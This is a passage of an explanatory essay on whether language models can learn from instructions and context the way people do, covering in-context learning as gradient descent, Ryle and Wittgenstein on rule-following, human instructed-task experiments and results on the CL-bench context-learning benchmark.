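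Researchers have begun to build designs that lie between a context and a fixed set of weights. Google's Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Another Google design, Nested Learning, has fast layers that respond to new information at once and slow layers that change little, to prevent forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. Nested Learning's test model, HOPE, was also small, with at most 1.3 billion weights, so these designs are better evidence that a middle ground exists than that it is useful.

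### Gradient descent within a context

Amodei told Patel about an early sign that models could learn from their context. When someone gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern. In effect it was doing linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) on numbers it had never seen, though it did so badly. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed how a network could do such a thing without changing its weights.

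Suppose the price y of a house is roughly some number w times its size x. A program that learns in the ordinary way stores w as a weight and adjusts it to reduce the average squared error over N known houses:

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

*Gradient descent*, the standard training method, moves w a small distance in the direction that reduces L fastest. With a step size of η, one step gives:

w_new = w − (η/N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

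If w starts at 0, this simplifies to w_new = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ·xᵢ. The predicted price of a new house of size x is then:

w_new · x = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

A transformer uses its context through an operation called *attention*. It computes a *key* and a *value* for each item in the context, and a *query* for the item it is working on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Ordinary attention first rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to one. *Linear attention* skips this step, which leaves:

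output = c · Σ valueᵢ · (keyᵢ · query)

Let each key be the size of a known house, each value its price, the query the size of the new house, and c equal to η/N. The attention layer's output then equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent. If houses have several features, the products of sizes become dot products and the argument still holds.

Suppose two known houses have sizes of 1 and 2, in hundreds of square metres, and prices of 2 and 4, in hundreds of thousands of pounds. If η is 0.2, then η/N is 0.1. Gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, and so predicts a price of 3 for a house of size 3. The attention layer multiplies the query, 3, by the two keys to get scores of 3 and 6. Its output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3, the same prediction, although the layer never calculates w.

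Both known houses fit w = 2 exactly, so the right answer is 6, and one step gets only halfway there. A second layer can repeat the operation on the remaining errors and reach 4.5, and a third can reach 5.25. The paper also shows that training can find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many small regression problems, and its predictions came to match those of one gradient step almost exactly.

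A system with fixed weights may therefore still be learning, and may be using the same rule as a system whose weights change. The economist Samuel Hammond used this idea in February 2026 to argue that in-context learning is "(almost) all you need". He wrote that a model's stored context makes it behave as if its weights had changed. He expects later systems to turn that context into a small change in the weights at the end of a session.

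But fitting a line is much simpler than judging a refund, and those networks were small and trained only for that task. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested Llama 7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and found that examples in its context changed its output differently from gradient descent on the same examples. A mismatch is also to be expected because a gradient step that uses all the examples together gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's answer often depends on the order of its examples.

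The construction also allows only about one step per layer. A network with a hundred layers could take about a hundred steps before producing its next word, while Byrnes's argument about imitating a learner concerns millions of steps. The layer retains nothing from the two houses once they leave the context. Dorovatas and Aljundi (2026) treat in-context learning as a complement to learning in the weights. They credit it with better generalisation from a few examples but see significant limitations in relying on it alone.

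### Why a model does not improve over months

If people and models differ only in degree, a model at work should show at least some of the improvement that an employee shows with practice. Patel complains that firms see little of this, and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* makes a similar point about AI research. People have prompted models to reflect on their failures and have updated the models' weights, contexts, memory banks and tools, with some success. None of this has made models as good at conducting research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice. Yet models collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any person, so they must be getting less out of it or losing it.

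In 2025, Greenblatt thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript tasks, but that no company offered this as an easy feature because there were simpler improvements to make first. He also thought that models mostly failed for other reasons. In programming, they could not yet match people who had three hours for a task, usually because the models got confused or planned poorly. Models now solve more ambitious problems over longer stretches, so these failures explain less of the gap than they did. Amodei told Patel that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, though programming may be a special case.

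*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how the programming tool Cursor learns from its customers. The model that suggests a programmer's next edit keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits people accept. Patel has seen no product whose model learns different things for different users, because one user's session provides too little data to improve the weights. Either a very large gap in sample efficiency or a difference in kind would produce this result.

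If the difference is one of degree, newer models with better memory should start from a higher level and also gain more over a series of related tasks. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a test called Continual Learning Bench that separates a model's initial ability from its improvement with experience, then checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes. The tasks have to be hard enough that models don't start near the top, where they would have little room to improve. If successive models start higher but gain no more from experience, that would count heavily against the view that scale and context are enough.

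Some of the forecasts will soon be easy to check. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and Lambert gave 2027 as the date for rapid adaptation.

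## The case that people and models both use both

On her first morning at a shop, a new employee reads that she must list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit yes. An hour later she does so. She has never done this job before, but reading the instruction was enough. A model that does the same has had months of training, some of it by reinforcement learning. According to the third view, both cases are normal, because people and models both use instructions and practice, and neither could follow instructions without a good deal of earlier training. On this view, the distinction is between two processes inside each learner, not between people and machines. The oldest argument for this view comes from philosophy and is only about people.

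### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a truth about how to act and then acting on it. People can also consider a truth well or badly. If considering it well required first considering another truth, and so on, nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

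Even the shop's rule that refunds go only to the account holder starts the regress. Suppose a customer signs his message Mike Evans, but the account belongs to Michael Evans. The shop could add a rule that common short forms count as the same name. The employee would then have to decide whether Mike is a common short form, and whether a Michael Evans at another address is the same man. More rules would settle some of these cases, but she would have to apply those too, and at some point she has to recognise the customer without consulting another rule.

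Ryle's own example is a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and still plays badly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies to the position. Ryle also borrows a case from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise stating that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts it but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because he can't infer a conclusion from premises. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) makes the same point about instruction manuals, which are useful only to someone who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it. Reading a manual is also a skill, so it would need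 its own manual if every skill did.

One reply is that people can use what they know without first considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes an example that the philosopher Carl Ginet gave in 1975. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door because she knows this will open it, but she doesn't need to put that knowledge into words. If Ginet is right, the regress never starts, and knowing how to do something could still be a kind of factual knowledge. Jason Stanley adds that if using a fact took know-how, then using know-how might take more know-how, and Ryle's own view would also lead to a regress.

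These replies weaken Ryle's conclusion about kinds of knowledge, but they matter less for the debate about instructions. On Ginet's account, too, the person at the door acts on what she knows without further guidance, and another sentence of instructions could not replace whatever lets her do this.

### The pupil who adds two

Ryle's chess player cannot apply the rules he has learned. Ludwig Wittgenstein asks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what makes one way of applying a rule the right one. He imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to continue series of numbers. At the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and he passes the teacher's tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way.

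The pupil has not made a slip in his arithmetic. He has understood "+2" as other people would understand this rule:

next number = n + 2 if n is below 1000
next number = n + 4 if n is from 1000 to 1999
next number = n + 6 if n is from 2000 to 2999, and so on

This rule and the ordinary one give the same answers below 1000, so every exercise the teacher marked fits both. Exercises up to 5000 would rule out this misunderstanding, but they would still fit other rules that differ from the ordinary one only above 5000, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules.

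Explaining the rule in words does not remove the difficulty. If the teacher says he meant the pupil to write the next number but one every time, the pupil may still understand "next but one" in an unusual way above 1000. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". This leads to a paradox. If any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation, it can also be made to break the rule under another, so the rule does not seem to determine which actions are correct.

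Wittgenstein's answer is that people do not usually interpret rules at all. A walker follows a signpost because others have trained her to react to signposts in that way, and because there is a settled custom of using them. If someone asks her to justify each step, she soon runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what she does. Such training is practice in the ordinary sense. The teacher does something, the pupil does it after him, and the teacher responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. (When Wittgenstein calls obeying a rule "a practice", he means a custom and not a set of exercises.)

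He also considers a case close to first-attempt performance. He says that, as things are, he could invent a game that nobody ever plays. He then asks whether someone could have done this if mankind had never played any games, and he seems to expect the answer to be no. Likewise, an employee can follow a policy that no one has followed before because she and the people around her have followed many others.

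In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke developed the paradox into a sceptical argument. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5 otherwise

All her earlier answers fit both plus and quus. If she meant quus, and wants to use the word as she did before, she should answer 5. The sceptic accepts her memory and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. A rule she once memorised cannot be that fact, because the sceptic can ask what she meant by the words of the rule. Her disposition to give certain answers is a better candidate, but it includes her mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine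 what he means, he means some function other than addition, and his answer is correct. People also have no disposition to give a particular answer when the numbers are too long for anyone to take in.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact settles which rule a person follows, and thinks people can do without such a fact. They say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough, which is useful when, for example, they want to buy five apples from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an objection that goes back to Paul Boghossian. "Say this only when his answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, so if no fact settles which rule anyone follows, no fact settles whether speakers are following that one. The solution therefore relies on the kind of fact it denies. Kripke may also have misread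 Wittgenstein, who says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke himself thought Wittgenstein would probably not approve of many of his formulations.

The sceptic's question is as hard to answer for a model as for a person. A model's weights produce its answer to 68 + 57, but they also produce its errors, so inspecting them would not by itself show which function it means. The debate about learning requires only a more modest part of Wittgenstein's argument, which is that learners who have seen the same examples go on in the same way because of what they already had in common. People share a biology, schooling and customs. A model learns what counts as "the same" mostly from text by people who share these things. It may therefore continue a series as they would and still differ from them in cases nobody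 has tested.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* and argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On this view, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. But if an instructor points to a swimmer and tells her, "That is a way you could swim too," she might correctly believe it and still be unable to swim.

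Stanley and Williamson reply that the swimmer must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning roughly that she must think of that way of swimming in a form she can act on. Critics complain that this is obscure, or that it brings back Ryle's know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve the problem of the swimmer. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, raises a different objection, based on the amnesic patient Henry M., who could gain and keep new know-how but no new knowledge of facts. That should be impossible if know-how is a form of factual knowledge.

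The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A program breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform. Similarly, on Pavese's account, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents it as a combination of steps she can carry out. The same instruction can therefore be enough for one reader and useless to another. "Check the name on the account" is a complete instruction for someone who can open the account and compare two names. "Kick from the hips and breathe out under water" may help someone who can already float, but it does little for someone who can't.

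If Pavese is right, Stanley and Williamson can agree with Ryle that a beginner needs more than a true sentence. Written instructions lead to good performance on the first attempt only when the reader can already perform the steps they mention and recognise the situations they describe. Philosophers can accept this without agreeing on what to call the reader's ability.

The argument alone does not show that the ability to follow a written policy must come from training. A pocket calculator adds correctly the first time anyone switches it on, because engineers built the procedure into it. But people and language models have to learn to follow a written policy. Nobody is born able to read, and Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, points out that following instructions is itself an achievement, which people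 master by practice and drill. A language model starts with random weights and would produce gibberish if someone gave it the shop's policy at that stage.

For models, the earlier training is largely pretraining. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, suggest that pretraining can work as a kind of *metalearning*, or learning how to learn. A web page might set out the rules of an unfamiliar card game and then describe a round of it. A network predicts the description better if it uses the rules. Over a very large number of such pages, training slowly adjusts the weights so that the network can quickly learn whatever rules it has just read, without further changes to the weights.

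Both people and models therefore depend on earlier training to succeed at a task on the first attempt from written instructions. Experiments are needed to determine how much training this takes and how closely it must resemble the new task.

### People doing new tasks from instructions

*Rapid instructed task learning*, a term psychologists take from Michael Cole and colleagues, is the ability to do a new task straight after reading or hearing instructions. Van 't Wout and Jarrold (2022) note in *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks* that other species can take many months to learn simple laboratory tasks that people learn from instructions almost at once.

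They tested 48 people online. Each person did six tasks, and each task had its own set of six pictures, such as an egg, a bus and a tent. Each picture was arbitrarily paired with one of six keys. Before each task, a screen showed the six pictures in the order of their keys for either 30 or 60 seconds. Then the pictures appeared one at a time, six times each, and participants tried to press the right key. They got feedback only when they were wrong.

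The experimenters wanted to know whether people turn such instructions into words. While the instruction screen was visible, but not during the tasks, participants said "tick, tick, tick" in time with a metronome, tapped a foot to it, or did nothing extra. Saying "tick" makes it hard to talk to oneself, and tapping is about equally demanding but leaves speech free.

People pressed the wrong key on 5.8 per cent of trials when they had no extra task, compared with about 83 per cent expected from guessing. The error rate was 7.8 per cent after foot tapping and 14.0 per cent after saying "tick". A second experiment with another 48 people cut the shorter viewing time to ten seconds. The gap in error rates between saying "tick" and tapping was then 10.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points when people had a minute. The instructions were pictures, but people seem to have put them into words,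 and this mattered most when they had little time.

These error rates are averages over a whole task, so they include some practice. But in the first experiment, people were mostly right from the start, and their error rate fell by only about 0.1 of a percentage point per trial, or about 3.5 points over the whole task. They also responded about 7 milliseconds faster with each trial, or roughly a quarter of a second over the task, when the average response took a little over a second. In this task, people were accurate mostly because of the instructions, and they got faster with practice.

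In an earlier study, the same two researchers had people learn similar pairings by trial and error. Saying "tick" also increased errors in that study, but only at the beginning of each task. People who learn by practice apparently start by telling themselves the rules they are discovering, so they use instructions even when nobody else provides them.

### Interference from rules that people have not yet used

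Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran found that a new instruction can affect people before they have carried it out. Participants read a rule such as "press right for letters from the beginning of the alphabet and left for letters from the end". Then they saw three letters and had to respond only to the middle one. In "BAB", all three letters are assigned to the right key. In "ZAZ", the middle letter is assigned to the right key and its neighbours to the left.

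Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran gave participants new rules and new items in each block and analysed the first trials, which experimenters normally discard as warm-up in such tasks. Participants were slower when the neighbouring letters were assigned to the other key. They had never responded to those letters under the new rule, so practice with it could not have caused the interference.

Pereg and Meiran (2019), in *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)*, point out another possible explanation. Seeing two Bs may bring the beginning of the alphabet to mind and so make A easier to recognise, whatever the rule about keys. Their task avoids this problem by showing one item at a time. Participants might read that X means right and Y means left. Before they use these rules, they see the same letters in red and press one fixed key, say the right one, to move on. When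 the letters turn green, the rules apply. Earlier studies with this task found that people are slower and make more mistakes when a red letter's rule calls for the other key, even though they know the rule does not apply yet.

Pereg and Meiran then gave participants either two or four new rules at a time. Those given four did worse when they first used the rules, but the interference from red letters did not change reliably. People can therefore prepare only a few new rules at once, which is one reason the employee needs to keep a 40-page policy open. A model with the whole policy in its context does not have this limit.

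In showing this interference, the participants resembled Wittgenstein's walker, who reacts to a signpost without interpreting it. But they had not trained with these particular signs. Years of following other instructions presumably made it possible for a single reading to have this effect.

### From words to action

Marcel Brass and colleagues explain such results with three phases. The reader first turns the words into a mental model of the task, then makes this model ready to use, and finally the right situation triggers the action. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, describe the change as a conversion from symbolic to actionable form, which people may achieve by imagining the movement. Anderson's theory of skill attributes a similar change to practice. If Brass and colleagues are right, part of this change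 can happen in seconds, before the first attempt.

The exact wording may affect how well this works. In a 2021 study that Baumann and Ruge describe, Pereg and Meiran asked people to follow two rules but stated only one. For example, they told participants that P went with the right key, and participants had to work out that T went with the left. On the first trial, participants did better with the stated rule than with the one they inferred.

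To see how long people keep relying on the words, Monsell and Graham used pictures whose names sounded alike, which makes them harder to keep apart in verbal memory. *Initial learning in the brain* (Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge, 2024) reports that the similar names slowed people down or caused errors for only a few trials after instructions. People who had learned by trial and error needed three times as many practice trials to reach the same level. Instructions may therefore help people sooner than unaided practice does to respond without relying on words, at least when the rules are simple.

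Fregni and colleagues also compared the two ways of learning in a brain scanner. Eighty people learned 24 sets of four drawings, with each drawing matched to one finger of the right hand. For some sets, the screen showed the correct button and participants only watched. For others, they pressed buttons and found out whether they were right. In a third condition, they watched a mixture of right and wrong choices with feedback, modelled on earlier participants' attempts, to separate the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of moving. Each drawing appeared four times during learning, then four more times while participants responded without feedback.

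Patterns of activity in several regions at the front and top of the brain showed the researchers which rule a participant was dealing with, however she had learned it. In most of these regions, the pattern for a rule was similar when people learned it and when they used it. Areas that control and sense movement also carried information about the rule while people read instructions with their fingers still, which supports the idea that people prepare the action as they read.

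The results fit the third view well, because the two ways of learning seem to lead to similar states in the same brain. But a scanner measures the combined activity of many nerve cells, so similar patterns could come from different mechanisms. The tasks also used only four fingers and a handful of familiar objects, so the results may not extend to skills like a saxophonist's breathing, which a beginner may not be able to turn into an actionable form by reading.

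In some computer models of the brain, the two kinds of learning share a path to action. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2013) describes models in which the cortex proposes an action and the basal ganglia, a deeper structure, allow or block it depending on how such actions have turned out before. The proposal can come from memorised instructions. If the brain works this way, trial and error shapes even the decision to follow instructions. The models show that such a design is possible, but do not test whether people use it.

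### Learning in context and in weights at the same time

In their category-learning experiment, Russin and colleagues trained a single network to learn new categories from context, then also let it change its weights as it worked on new tasks. It reproduced both human effects, learning better from examples grouped in blocks when a short rule defined the categories and from shuffled examples when the boundary between categories was diagonal.

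The network did so because its weights changed much only when its context was not enough. When the rule was short and the items came in blocks, it worked out the rule from context and was almost perfect immediately, so there were few errors to change its weights. When the same items were shuffled, it did worse at first, but the errors changed its weights and it soon caught up. With the diagonal boundary, context helped little and the errors were large. If the items came in blocks, the resulting weight changes made the network forget the first category, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Shuffling the items prevented this.

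The same mechanism creates a trade-off between flexibility and retention. Suppose the right output is 1 and each training step moves a weight by a tenth of the error. If the network outputs 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the weight moves by 0.08. If the context has brought the output up to 0.95, the weight moves by only 0.005, one sixteenth as much. A learner that quickly does well from context therefore stores little in its weights, and may retain little once the context is gone. Russin and colleagues point to a similar pattern in people, who learn simple rules quickly when they can hold them in working memory but then retain them less well.

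So if the shop trained a model on thousands of refund chats with the policy always in view, the model might make so few errors that its weights absorbed little of the policy. People do not always follow this pattern. The support workers who stuck most closely to their AI assistant's suggestions kept a gain when the assistant failed. They may have learned by thinking about why a suggestion was good, which a rule based only on errors does not account for.

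Russin and colleagues also gave networks a task with more structure, in which each coloured animal had a place on a grid. The colour determined the column and the animal determined the row. If a network learns that the blue elephant is in column 3 and the red alligator is in row 2, it can work out that the blue alligator belongs in column 3, row 2. The networks saw nine combinations, covering one full row and one full column, and had to place the others. Networks trained in advance to learn from context could do this. Like people, they learned better when the row and the column came in separate blocks.

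Existing language models are a better test of the advantage of blocks because nobody trained them on blocked examples to produce it. When Russin and colleagues gave them the animal task in context, they also combined colours and animals correctly and did better when the examples came in blocks. Ordinary pretraining can therefore give a model at least one human-like learning pattern.

Patel could accept all this and still object that a commercial model, with its fixed weights, lacks one of the two kinds of learning the experimental network had. A defender of the third view can answer that this reflects when companies train their models, not what kinds of learning models are capable of. That is a fair answer to the claim that models cannot learn by practice, but a model learning on the job may still need vastly more examples than a person for each lasting change.

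### Networks that follow instructions for unseen tasks

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural Language Instructions Induce Compositional Generalization in Networks of Neurons*, built a system in which both kinds of learning are easy to see. A language model, already trained on text, turned a written instruction into a list of numbers. A second network received these numbers along with simulated visual input and had to produce the right movement.

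The researchers used 50 simple tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. In one, the network had to respond in the direction of a signal, and in another, in the opposite direction. Others required it to choose the stronger of two signals or decide whether two signals matched. The second network practised most of the tasks, with feedback that changed its weights. The researchers then held its weights fixed and gave it written instructions for tasks it had never attempted. The best version got an average of 83 per cent right on these tasks.

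This first-attempt performance came from two kinds of earlier training. The language model had learned from text which instructions were similar in meaning, and the best versions used language models that had learned to capture the meaning of whole sentences. The second network had practised tasks that shared parts with the new ones. If it could already respond towards a signal, respond away from it and choose the stronger of two signals, it only had to combine these skills in a new way to respond away from the stronger one. The experiment therefore does not show that text can teach a network a task when it has learned none of the parts.

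The researchers also ran the process in reverse. A network learned an unfamiliar task with no instructions, only feedback on its movements, and then wrote a description of the task. A partner network could perform the task using that description. These tasks, however, were simple enough to describe completely in a sentence or two.

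## Whether having a rule is enough to apply it

Instructions for most jobs don't fit into a sentence or two. The shop's policy runs to 40 pages, and a reply about one dented kettle may have to follow a dozen of its rules at once. Someone who knows every rule, like Ryle's chess player, may still apply them badly. Researchers can test a language model for the same failure by giving it all the information a task needs and counting how often it acts on that information correctly.

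### A test built on new knowledge

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, created a test called CL-bench for this purpose. Experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,400 tokens each, containing knowledge very unlikely to be in a model's pretraining data. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, and drew on very new or obscure sources. They then wrote 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Around half of the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

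GPT-5.1 checks each answer against the task's list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and counts it as correct only if it meets all of them. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so general knowledge is almost no help. With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

| What the context contains | Tasks | Ten models, average (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) |
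|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as fictional case law | 663 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| Rule systems, such as a new game or programming language | 566 | 17.3 | 23.7 |
| Procedures, such as a product manual or workflow | 471 | 18.5 | 23.8 |
| Data or simulations with patterns to discover | 199 | 11.8 | 18.1 |

The middle two rows are closest to the shop's policy, but results within them vary a good deal. Among rule systems, every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. Most models solved less than 15 per cent of the tasks on new mathematical systems.

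One context documents an invented drone-delivery service. The model must turn an operator's requests into a program that uses only documented commands, and must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative. In one task, the operator wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as nonexistent and refused to use it. But its alternative left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and failed the task.

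CL-bench scores are much lower than the 82.2 per cent of conversations that expert-built customer-service systems passed, but CL-bench is also marked much more strictly. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran GPT-5.1 at a medium setting and found that it met 76 per cent of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6 per cent of the tasks. If a task had 17 criteria and the model had an independent 76 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all 17 in 0.76¹⁷ of such tasks, or about 1 per cent. The real figure is much higher because failures cluster in some tasks, but the calculation shows how an answer that is mostly right can often count as wrong. With independent errors, a model would have to meet 96 per cent of the criteria to solve half of such tasks. GPT-5.1 missed 281 tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, by a single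 criterion.

Newer models have raised the scores only a little. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a comparison from late September, Hy4-preview solved 27.6 per cent of the tasks, Kimi K3 27.0 and Qwen3.8 23.9. That comparison leaves out the latest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may do better. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1 per cent as the best reported result, achieved by GPT-5.1 with a harness that made the model list the rules and check its work. Scores are lower on CL-bench Life, a related test with 405 tasks based on everyday situations, where Hy4-preview solved 21.5 per cent.

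Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something people naturally do, but they tested no people. Doing so would be difficult because the experts who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to follow it. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices the texts and a fixed time to study them. Until someone does this, we cannot conclude from the scores that models are worse than people at using new instructions. A new employee given 40 pages of policy might also do badly if missing one detail out of 17 counted as failure. Psychologists have found that people do new tasks well immediately after instruction, but mostly when the tasks have no more than a handful of simple rules. Human annotators who checked GPT-5.1's marking of 100 answers found it accurate a little over 90 per cent of the time, so even a person who made no mistakes might not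 score 100 per cent.

### Four causes of failure

Suppose a model with the full policy refunds the wrong person for the kettle. It may not have found the rule about account holders. It may have found the rule but done what most shops do, because pretraining made that habit stronger. It may have taken "account holder" to include anyone with the order number. Or it may have understood the rule and then compared the wrong two names. A better search would help if the model missed the rule, and clearer wording would help if it misunderstood the rule, but neither would prevent it from comparing the wrong names.

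Dou and colleagues sorted failed answers by what was wrong with them. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3 per cent ignored something in the context, 61.5 per cent misused something in it, and 35.3 per cent broke a formatting instruction, with many doing more than one of these. These labels describe the errors but not their causes. A model may ignore a rule because it never found it or because a habit overrode it, and it may misuse a rule because it misunderstood it or made a slip.

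Zhong and colleagues first assumed that models fail because they cannot find the relevant passages in a long text. They tried twelve methods meant to help, including several that search the context for passages related to the request. None improved GPT-5.1's score by more than one percentage point.

They then found that only 22.6 per cent of the criteria clearly concern facts that the answer should state. Another 55.4 per cent concern local rules about how to answer, such as the order of steps, a required label or the treatment of an exception. In one example, the user asks the model to record anomalies in a stream of events, and the context says that if an event number is missing, the log must contain a warning in exact words. A model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words fails.

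Although 95.5 per cent of these local rules can be traced to the context, the request itself contains clues to fewer than a quarter of them. This is why searching for text related to the request helps so little. For example, the man with the kettle writes about a dent, and nothing in his message would lead a search to the page on account holders.

When Zhong and colleagues asked the model to list a task's local rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4 per cent of the rules in the criteria and contradicted fewer than 0.5 per cent. The model could therefore find the rules when asked. A harness that made it write the list, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it raised the score from 22.6 to 28.1 per cent. The list alone accounted for about 3.5 points of this gain. Lists from other tasks lowered the score to below the original 22.6 per cent, and a general self-critique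 that used as much computation did not help.

This is good evidence that failing to look for rules causes some of the errors. But the model still failed more than 70 per cent of the tasks when given a nearly complete list of the rules, and it broke about a quarter of the rules on the order of steps. The harness also showed the model sample lists from other CL-bench tasks, so part of the gain may have come from learning what the markers tend to check.

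**Habits from training.** A small model given a dishwasher manual may answer from what it already knows about dishwashers, making assumptions that the manual does not support. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Context-CoT*. They fine-tuned small models on worked answers that first copy out the relevant rules and then apply them, and they report that the models then ignored the context much less often.

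Familiar documents can hide this failure, because a model that answers from memory will usually be right. *Learning to Learn from Context* describes a model that answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. When the researchers changed the names and numbers in the standard, the model's score fell almost to zero. A shop could test its model by changing the refund period in the policy from 30 days to 23 and checking whether the model still gives 30 as the answer.

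Stronger models seem to be better at noticing the context than at using it. Among the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested, the share of failures in which the model ignored something in the context ranged from 66.3 per cent for one of the weakest to 55.3 per cent for the best. The share in which the model misused something was between 60 and 66 per cent for all ten. *CLBench-V* (2026), a similar test that includes images, also separates missed evidence from misused information. The best of the six models tested scored 0.28 overall.

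A model can quote a rule correctly and still misunderstand it, so the nearly perfect lists in Zhong and colleagues' experiment do not rule out misunderstanding. Two parts of CL-bench use legal material. In one, the model must find and apply explicit provisions. In the other, it must identify the parties to a dispute, weigh the evidence and reason from legal principles. Models did much better with the provisions, in one case by more than 25 points. The gap may reflect such misunderstanding, which would fit Wittgenstein's point that a rule does not settle its own application, but the disputes may simply be longer or involve more steps.

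If misunderstanding were the main problem, more reasoning should help, because the model would have more chance to work out what a rule means. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. A more direct test would be to ask the model separately what each rule implies for a given case, such as whether a flatmate who has the order number counts as the account holder. If the model answered correctly but still refunded the flatmate, misunderstanding the rule would not explain the error.

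### Slips over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues removed every cause of error except slips in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired common English words with whole numbers. At each turn they told the model which words to look up, and it had to add the numbers to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and a complete plan, with nothing to interpret and nothing from pretraining that favored a different answer.

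Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones. A small difference in accuracy per step is enough to produce this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The length at which it has even odds of a perfect run is therefore:

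n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right can take about 69 steps before a mistake becomes more likely than not. A model at 99.9 per cent can take about 693, though a test of single steps would barely distinguish the two. For a refund that takes ten steps, the first model makes at least one mistake in almost one case in ten, and the second in about one in a hundred.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues found that it fell, and that the growing length of the context was only part of the reason. They wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and the models made more new mistakes when their histories contained more old ones. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned in writing before each answer. The reasoning models could also complete far more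 steps in one turn. GPT-5 completed more than a thousand, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432.

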